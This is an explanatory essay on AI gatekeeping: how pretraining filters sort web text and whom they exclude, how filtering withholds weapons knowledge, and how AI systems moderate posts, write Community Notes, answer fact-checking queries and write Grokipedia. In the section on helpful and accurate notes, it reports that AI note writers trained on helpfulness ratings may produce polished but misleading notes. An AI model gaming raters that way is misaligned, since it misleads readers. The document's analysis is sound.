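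Filtering by a single score also discards a lot of useful text. At Amazon, three classifiers had sorted a huge web collection into 200 levels, and the usual cutoff would have kept mainly the top one. Varshney and colleagues searched the nine levels just below it and kept only pages that assumed some education, contained a fair amount of reasoning and would not go out of date, about 10% of the text. Models trained on these pages did better at mathematics and coding than models trained on the whole top level. Their loss on coding tests, which is lower when a model assigns the correct answer a higher probability, was 13.7% lower.

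How strict a filter should be depends on what the model is for. Varshney and colleagues found that strict filters generally favoured reasoning and coding, while looser ones preserved more of the broad factual knowledge that MMLU tests. Facts are scattered across many kinds of page, including some that contain little reasoning. The researchers suggest using loose filters in the training stage that builds knowledge and strict ones in a later stage that concentrates on reasoning.

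News and editorials made up 89% of the most time-sensitive text in the collection, so a filter that keeps only lasting information drops a lot of news, including stories that a good copy desk had checked.

### Whose writing gets left out

Gururangan and colleagues also ran the rebuilt GPT-3 filter on 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. Articles scored higher if they came from larger schools and from wealthier, better educated and more urban areas. Each effect was modest. Where local home values were twice as high, the average score was one percentage point higher, and all the measured factors together explained 14% of the variation between schools. Subject mattered far more. Opinion pieces entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 points higher than pieces about food.

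*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) extended this work to 10.3 million websites, using the pages on which site owners describe themselves. The researchers applied ten filters and found that several quality classifiers acted largely as topic filters. When they removed the tenth of all pages that a GPT-3-style classifier scored lowest, they lost 33% of the pages from home inspectors' sites. When they kept only the highest-scoring tenth, they kept 38% of the pages from news correspondents. The classifier cannot account for the fact that a home inspector may know more about damp walls than a correspondent does.

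In the language check, one widely used program removed English pages from Eastern Asia 2.4 times as often as those from Northern Europe. Some of the removed pages mixed English with another language, and others contained names that the program mistook for foreign text. Filters also removed organisations' pages more often than individuals', although Lucy and colleagues had expected organisations' polished prose to pass more often.

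These two studies examined filters from 2023 or earlier, but they still shape the discussion. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, cite the school newspaper study as evidence that developers' values enter a model through its quality filter. FineWeb-Edu offers newer, indirect evidence. In Penedo and colleagues' comparison, a model trained on FineWeb-Edu predicted Wikipedia and academic papers better than one trained on FineWeb, but it was worse at predicting tweets in African American English and posts from the forum 4chan. Many developers would consider the 4chan result a smaller loss.

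In the most recent audit, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) applied four filters designed to remove toxic text to sentences from a 2024 web snapshot. One filter, a list of sexual terms, flagged 77% of sentences that mentioned transgender people and 49% of those that mentioned cisgender people. It also flagged 61% of sentences about women and 47% of those about men. Another, a list of slurs, flagged sentences about transgender people slightly less often than those about cisgender people.

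These percentages cover only sentences that at least one of the four filters flagged. They don't show how much more likely a filter is to remove an ordinary sentence because it mentions a woman. Stranisci and colleagues also asked two linguistics students to read 500 sentences, and the students would have kept 88.5% of the ones the filters flagged. The researchers deliberately included many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, so the filters probably do better than this on average. Still, a copy editor can usually distinguish an insult from a sentence about insults, which a list of words can't do.

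### Withholding dangerous knowledge

Some filters aim instead to keep a model from learning things that would help someone build a weapon. They remove accurate pages too, because correct instructions are more dangerous than wrong ones.

EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes an experiment in filtering text about biological risks out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. A list of about 6,000 specialist terms was used to flag documents, roughly a tenth of the total. In one version, a classifier then selected which of these to remove. The best filters lowered the model's score on a test of biological-risk knowledge almost to the level of guessing, with little or no loss on other tests. Further training on biology papers raised the score again, but it stayed below that of the model trained on unfiltered text.

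*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) reports a smaller effect from filtering out text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing (2.9 of 8.7 percentage points). Tests of general ability showed no significant loss.

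A gatekeeper that does well on artificial examples may fail on real ones. Chen and colleagues found that the classifier that did best on documents written by a language model needed too much compute to run on everything, so they used it to recheck what a lighter classifier had flagged. With this second check, filtering no longer reduced harmful knowledge. They suspect that real web documents differ too much from the artificial ones. The same doubt applies to tests of AI reviewers that use errors planted in scientific papers.

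All these filters accept or reject whole documents, so rejecting a dangerous document also removes its harmless passages. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead, much as an editor might cut a paragraph and print the rest. They used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and reduced models' medical ability as much as document filtering did while harming other abilities less. The method worked better on larger models.

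### The editor's other jobs

Training filters do one of a gatekeeper's six jobs, choosing, on an enormous scale. They catch some errors of form, such as garbled or repeated text, but they don't check claims. A quality classifier would probably give the Surgisphere study of Covid-19 patients a good score, because the study reads like science.

The filters also don't help authors improve. The owner of the page about leaves never learns that it scored 2, or why, and has no one to appeal to. Varshney and colleagues mention that some developers have a language model rewrite low-scoring pages instead of discarding them. This is the closest the process comes to copy-editing, but the rewritten page goes into the training data, not back to its author. The filters don't deter careless writing either, because people don't take more care for a gatekeeper they have never heard of. Ziems and colleagues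 point out that many people whose writing ends up in training data don't know it is there.

Readers also lose certification. A reader of *The Lancet* knows that the journal accepted the paper, though acceptance doesn't guarantee quality. Someone who reads a chatbot's answer cannot see which pages the model learned from or what scores the filters gave them.

FineWeb removes duplicates only within each snapshot, so it could contain both the original and the corrected version of a newspaper story. Hugging Face is accountable for its choices in one respect, because it published the data, the code and the classifier, and outsiders have used them to find faults. Outsiders cannot audit filters that are kept secret, and Penedo and colleagues say that developers often treat such choices as trade secrets.

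Authors also have fewer second chances with these filters than with journals. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz examined three classifiers, one from Hugging Face and two from Nvidia, that all build on the same small embedding model. A page that one of them undervalues may well do badly with the others. This risk is smaller when developers use different methods. Lucy and colleagues found only a weak correlation between two filters that had both learned from Wikipedia, one a classifier and the other a measure of how predictable the text was.

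### Can a model sort out the truth later?

A developer could reply that checking each page is unnecessary. A newspaper reader may see one story on a subject, while a model learns from thousands of pages that contradict one another and can weigh them afterwards. It can also look up better sources when someone asks a question.

Some evidence supports this. The best models found nearly all the planted errors in the *BMJ* papers, so learning from unchecked text evidently doesn't prevent a model from recognising a flawed argument. EleutherAI's filtered models did little better than guessing on questions about biology papers, but they came close to the unfiltered model when given the relevant abstract. A gap in the training data therefore need not be permanent if the model can find a good source later.

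But EleutherAI gave the models only the correct abstract, with no misleading or contradictory text. The result shows that models can use a source, but it is little evidence of whether they can choose between sources. The *BMJ* test is also limited, because a reader can often find a flaw in a trial's methods from the report itself, whereas a false date or an invented quotation may look plausible.

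Weighing many pages against each other works only if their errors are reasonably independent. Removing duplicates helps a little, because it stops one article from counting hundreds of times within a snapshot. But the program compares only wording, so if a hundred sites repeat a rumour in their own words, all hundred versions can get through and look like independent confirmation, as the *New York Times*'s sources on Iraq did.

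Researchers could use retracted papers to test directly whether removing false findings from training text makes a model more accurate. They could train two models on the same collection, leaving the retracted papers out of one copy, and then ask both models about the false findings, with and without the retraction notice in the prompt. If the two models' answers were equally accurate without the notice, checking every page would add little. If the model trained on the retracted papers repeated the false findings unless the notice was in the prompt, its users would depend on a search system to find the correction every time.

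## AI moderation and fact-checking on public platforms

AI now moderates posts on platforms such as Facebook and X and writes corrections to them. Chatbots also answer users who ask whether a claim is true.

### A score and a threshold

A typical moderation system scores each post by how likely it is to break a particular rule. The software removes posts that score above the highest threshold the company has set. It may show those in a middle band to fewer people, label them, or send them to a human moderator. Authors can often appeal a removal, but they may never find out that a post is being shown to fewer people, because it stays up.

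Even a small false-alarm rate causes trouble when violations are rare. Suppose a platform receives a million posts, of which 1,000 break a rule.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Violating posts removed | 950 of 1,000 (95%) | 700 of 1,000 (70%) |
| Legitimate posts removed | 9,990 of 999,000 (1%) | 200 of 999,000 (0.02%) |
| Share of removals that are mistakes | 91% | 22% |

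A reviewer who wrongly objected to only 1% of sound papers would be very useful to a journal, because flawed submissions are common. In this example, violating posts are rare, so the same error rate means that more than nine in ten removals are mistakes. The higher threshold avoids most of these mistakes but leaves 300 violating posts up.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, estimated in January 2025 that one or two of every ten removals in the previous month might have been mistakes. It announced that it would set a higher confidence threshold for removing posts automatically. Meta later reported that mistakes in the United States had fallen by about half by early 2025, and that the share of Facebook views that went to violent and graphic content had risen from at most 0.07% to about 0.09%. Other things changed in those months too, but a higher threshold would be expected to have both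 effects.

### From human moderators to AI

Meta has since given much of its human moderators' work to language models. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that AI was doing half of the company's content review by June 2026. The 90% in that headline may be too broad. *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report, says human review could fall by more than 90% for some types of content, and that people usually handle appeals.

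Meta says that in its latest tests the AI systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations. *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) summarises a much worse account that employees gave the Guardian. They said the systems often miss nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and take down posts that should stay up. They also said that users now find it harder to get a mistake fixed, because some of the remaining teams have only half their former staff.

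Both accounts could be accurate. An average across all posts can improve while decisions in smaller languages get worse, and a mistake does more harm if nobody is available to reverse it. Meta's figures would be more informative if the company broke them down by language and explained who decided what counted as a mistake.

### How Community Notes chooses a note

Community Notes, a programme on X, adds corrections to posts instead of removing the posts. A contributor proposes a short note with a source, and other contributors rate it helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X publishes the note under the post only if contributors who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

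To work this out, X fits a formula to all the ratings, which Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, sets out:

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is the average of all ratings and iᵤ is how generous a particular rater tends to be. The rater's viewpoint is fᵤ and the note's is fₙ. The program estimates both from patterns of agreement, without asking anyone about politics, but on X negative values of fᵤ correspond closely to the left and positive values to the right. The note's helpfulness after accounting for the other terms is iₙ. X's main scoring model requires iₙ to be at least 0.40 and fₙ to be between −0.5 and 0.5, among other conditions.

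Suppose μ and iᵤ add up to 0.3 for every rater, right-leaning raters have a viewpoint of 0.6 and left-leaning raters −0.6.

| | Partisan note (iₙ = 0.20, fₙ = 0.8) | Broadly helpful note (iₙ = 0.45, fₙ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted rating from the right | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| Predicted rating from the left | 0.02 | 0.69 |
| Average if 80% of raters are on the right | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Published? | No | Yes, if it meets the other conditions |

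A simple average would give the two notes the same score. The formula attributes the partisan note's popularity to its viewpoint, so a large group on one side can't get a note published by outvoting the other side.

Under the formula, a note also needs a fair number of ratings, because X's method pulls iₙ towards zero, as if every note started with about nine extra ratings that showed no helpfulness. If the real ratings average 0.6 after the other terms are subtracted, the note needs 18 of them to reach 0.40. If they average 0.5, it needs 36.

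Laprevotte reports that X publishes about 9% of proposed notes, on average 26 hours after the post appeared. Of 529,847 unpublished notes that failed only the 0.40 test, about a third would pass if they kept receiving ratings like the ones they already had. But notes tend to stop receiving ratings, and 44% of the older notes in that group received none after the first day from contributors whose ratings count.

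Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once its ratings are at least as strong, on eight measures, as those of several notes X has already published. When applied to past data, this rule selected 35,945 additional notes. Raters judged them about as helpful as the notes that X's system had published but the rule had not selected, which suggests that X could publish more notes without lowering its standard.

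Delay limits how much even a good note can reduce a post's spread. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared. But Laprevotte cites evidence that notes have typically appeared after about 80% of a post's engagement. If that holds for reposts, a note prevents only about 9% of a post's total reposts (0.46 × 20%).

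### Notes written by AI

Since September 2025, X has let AI systems propose notes, which human contributors rate like any others. Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes at X's parent company, describe how an AI writer qualifies. X looks at its 50 most recent trial notes:

- At least 95% must have links that work.
- At least 98% must pass a classifier for harassment and abuse.
- Enough of them must score well on a model that predicts whether people will find a note helpful, based on whether it addresses the post's claims without adding opinion.

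None of these checks establishes whether a note is true. After qualifying, a writer earns a larger daily quota by getting more notes published. The quota depends on its success rate, which is the number of notes rated helpful minus the number rated unhelpful, divided by all its notes except those that too few people rated. A 10% rate allows 50 notes a day, and a 20% rate allows 500.

Three studies compare how often X published AI and human notes. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* covers the first seven months. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) covers a later period. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), Li and Bakker built their own AI writer and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts.

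| Study | Period | AI notes published | Human notes published |
|---|---|---|---|
| R Street Institute | September 2025 – March 2026 | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| De and colleagues | February – May 2026 | 14.1% | 9.0% |
| Li and Bakker | November 2025 – January 2026 | 13.1% | 18.0% |

Timing may partly explain the AI's apparent defeat in Li and Bakker's study. X let the AI writer see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so on posts with both kinds of note, two thirds of the human notes came first. The AI notes had a median of 22 ratings and the human ones 51, and the scoring formula penalises notes with few ratings. When Li and Bakker counted only raters who had judged every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher, 0.21 against 0.18.

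Raters across the political spectrum scored the AI notes higher than human notes. The advantage was about 10 points on a 100-point scale among centrist and left-leaning raters, but only about one point among right-leaning raters.

AI writers have also become faster. X's own system, the Community Writer, can see a much larger selection of posts, some within minutes of being posted. In June 2026, it submitted the first surviving note on 60% of the posts for which someone else also wrote one. It produced 52% of all published notes while using 22% of contributors' ratings, partly because it deletes notes that get poor early ratings.

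Having people and AI write a note together has worked less well. In X's Collaborative Notes, a language model drafts a note and revises it in response to contributors' suggestions. De and colleagues found that the suggestions improved the notes, especially when they challenged a draft's main claim. But X published only 1.8% of these notes, mainly because too few people took part. Most of the notes were on posts that had no other notes.

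### Helpful and accurate notes

A helpful rating is only indirect evidence that a note is true. Miller and colleagues cite a study that found 97% of a sample of notes about Covid-19 vaccines entirely accurate, but the study predates AI writers. The Community Writer's developers trained one of its models on what people had previously found helpful. According to *Everything that could go wrong with X's new AI-written community notes*, X warned in its own research paper that such training might let polished but misleading notes pass more easily. Much the same problem arises when a human author writes to please an AI reviewer.

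AI-written fact-checking notes on X have contained errors. In October 2025 an AI writer proposed a note saying that a new video of a large protest in Boston dated from 2017. X never published the note, but screenshots of the draft spread and Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim, as CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) reports. Another AI note stated that Donald Trump's presidency had ended in 2021, although he was in his second term. Human raters stopped that note.

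Human raters can also fail to agree on a correct note. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes a false claim that officials had rigged the count in the Los Angeles mayoral election. The Associated Press and law enforcement officials disputed it, and people and AI systems proposed notes, but none won enough support from both sides. Before the November 2026 midterms, the company NewsGuard found that 93.1% of the false election claims it examined on X had no note (*X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says*, The Straits Times, 2026).

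Faster AI writing won't solve this problem, because these notes lack agreement. DiResta's AI writer also had trouble finding evidence, since many state and local government websites block automated visitors. It often had to wait for a journalist or fact-checker to publish what an official had already said.

X's Community Notes was supposed to take decisions about truth away from the company. By September 2026, six accounts run by X were writing 55% of published notes, according to DiResta (2026) in *Briefing*. X's engineers say their system follows the same rules as other AI writers, and human raters still decide what to publish. But DiResta points out that X can produce far more drafts than a volunteer can. In June its accounts generated about 240,000 drafts, of which about 3,600 were published.

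A company that writes most of the corrections strongly influences which posts get corrected. Miller and colleagues see AI as adding to human work, because no human had proposed a note for 42% of the posts with a published note. They infer that people saw the AI note and were satisfied with it. Some people may instead have stopped writing notes.

### Meta without fact-checkers

Until 2025, Meta paid independent organisations to check posts in the United States. When they rated a post false, Meta labelled it and showed it to fewer people. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end this programme and introduce notes modelled on X's. A note on Facebook, Instagram or Threads does not reduce a post's reach, so the change ended that penalty as well as the expert checks.

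Meta's *Community Notes PAO* states that the company still removes misinformation likely to contribute directly to imminent physical harm or to interference with political processes.

The new system publishes few of the notes proposed, 6% according to Laprevotte. *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren't always fact checks* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reviews the 2026 midterms, the first national vote since the change, and finds that volunteers behaved differently from professionals. Their notes covered politicians' posts, which Meta had exempted from the old programme, but some of the notes were not fact-checks.

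We can infer little from this about whether Americans now believe more false claims. To find out, researchers would need to compare how far similar false posts spread before and after the change, ideally using countries where Meta has not yet replaced its fact-checkers as a control. The Oversight Board, a body Meta created to review its moderation, considered a wider rollout in *Community Notes*. It concluded that notes could improve discussion if they were fast, numerous and hard to manipulate, but could contribute to harm under repressive governments, in some elections, and during crises and conflicts.

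Volunteers and professional fact-checkers are not complete substitutes for each other. Miller and colleagues cite research showing that notes on common false claims tend to build on professional fact-checks. In *Fact-checking at a crossroads*, 29 fact-checkers described notes and AI writers as useful support that could not replace them. They have an obvious interest in that conclusion, but DiResta's experience with her AI writer suggests the same. If platforms stop paying for professional checks, volunteers and AI systems may have less to cite.

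### Asking a chatbot

Many users now skip the notes and ask a chatbot. The news site Indicator describes a study estimating that X users sent almost 1.4 million fact-checking requests to Grok, the platform's own chatbot, and its rival Perplexity. On a sample of posts that professional fact-checkers had also checked, Grok agreed with them about 55% of the time and Perplexity about 58%. The fact-checkers agreed with each other only 64% of the time, so Grok fell about 9 percentage points short of the human standard and Perplexity about 6.

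Another study described by Indicator found that people requested, wrote and rated fewer notes after Grok arrived than expected from earlier trends. The estimate is uncertain because those trends were based on only three months of data. If it is right, convenient answers from a chatbot are drawing people away from a system that depends on volunteers.

Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test of fifteen language models on more than 6,000 claims rated by the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact. The models had to predict which of six labels, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", PolitiFact had given each claim. They did poorly on their own, and web search helped only moderately. Giving them summaries of PolitiFact's articles more than tripled their average F1 score.

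The test is demanding, because a model that calls a claim "False" gets no credit if PolitiFact chose "Pants on Fire". But the summaries nearly gave away the answer. The improvement shows that models can use a good fact-check once somebody has written it, which is much easier than investigating a new claim.

A chatbot can also fail by answering when it should decline. NewsGuard asked ten leading chatbots about false claims in the news and found that the chatbots repeated the claims 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same period, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. NewsGuard wrote some of the prompts to draw out false statements, so the 35% is not the error rate an ordinary user would see.

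Broadcasters have tested AI assistants on ordinary questions about the news. In February 2025 the BBC reported that 51% of answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity had significant problems. Of the answers that cited BBC articles, 19% introduced factual errors. In a follow-up by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed about 3,000 answers and found a significant problem in 45% of them. Poor sourcing was the most common fault, affecting 31% of answers, while 20% had major accuracy problems. Some assistants still named Francis as pope after his death.

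The journalists knew they were judging AI, and their employers compete with it for readers. The study also had no human comparison, so its 45% figure is hard to interpret. In Maier's survey, people quoted in American newspapers found errors in 61% of the stories, although the two percentages measure different things. The study tested assistants from mid-2025, so the 45% figure is a poor guide to the best models of late 2026. Sourcing may be the more lasting concern, because readers can't check a claim if they can't trace it to its source.

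### Grokipedia

Grokipedia, an encyclopedia launched in October 2025 by Elon Musk's company xAI, goes further by having the language model Grok write and edit the articles. On Wikipedia, volunteers do this work and argue in public about which sources to accept.

*What did Elon change?* (2025) compared Grokipedia with Wikipedia at Grokipedia's launch and found that Grokipedia drew heavily on Wikipedia. Its articles were longer and had many more citations, but it had dropped many of Wikipedia's restrictions on sources. It cited more sources of questionable quality. In some cases it cited conversations with Grok itself, which add no independent support because the model is citing its own earlier answers.

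*Epistemic Substitution* (2025) matched Wikipedia and Grokipedia articles by title. Academic and news sources made up a smaller share of Grokipedia's citations, both in 1,000 of Wikipedia's most revised articles and in 200 articles on core topics collected in September 2026. Grokipedia's share of academic sources was lower in 69% of the first group and 88% of the second. It also had fewer citations per 1,000 words, though its articles are so long that it could still have more citations in total.

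These audits measure the quality of sources better than the accuracy of articles, since an article can cite a poor source for a true statement or misreport a good one. To measure accuracy, experts could check a random sample of claims from both encyclopedias without being told which encyclopedia each claim came from, although Grokipedia's style might give it away. Even a well-written AI encyclopedia needs updates to correct its mistakes, and DiResta found that Grokipedia had stopped updating its entries, according to Indicator's *AI Community Notes tracker*.

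### A claim that Facebook removed

Gatekeepers can also suppress a claim that deserves a hearing. In February 2021, Facebook began removing posts that said Covid-19 was man-made or manufactured. That May, 18 scientists wrote in *Science* that a laboratory accident and natural spread from animals both remained viable explanations. Later that month, Facebook stopped removing the claim, citing continuing investigations into the virus's origin. Meta eventually rolled back its broader Covid-19 misinformation rules after advice from the Oversight Board, according to Engadget's *Meta asks the Oversight Board to weigh in (a little)* (2025).

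Facebook treated the origin of the virus as settled when it was not, and removed posts that raised the question. The origin is still disputed, so Facebook was not suppressing a known truth. Its rule also referred to a manufactured virus, which is different from a laboratory leak because a natural virus can escape from a laboratory too.

AI moderators applying the same rule would probably have made the same mistake. RedUSERS's *Meta quiere moderar el 90% del contenido de sus redes con IA* (2026) reports that Meta trained its current moderation model on human moderators' decisions. A model trained that way in 2021 would have learned to remove the claim, and might have done so more consistently than tired human moderators. Enforcing a bad rule more consistently does more harm because fewer posts slip through.

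An AI system that assessed the claim independently might have done no better. In early 2021 it would have been trained mostly on text from 2020, the year a group of scientists published a statement in *The Lancet* condemning suggestions of an unnatural origin as conspiracy theories. A good model might still have treated the statement as opinion and rated the evidence inconclusive. Researchers could check this by training a model only on text from before February 2021 and testing it on the claim.

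Under Community Notes, the post might have stayed up without a note. Opinion on the laboratory leak divided along party lines in the United States, so a note calling the claim false would have struggled to win support from both sides. The false story about a rigged count in Los Angeles stayed up without a note for the same reason.
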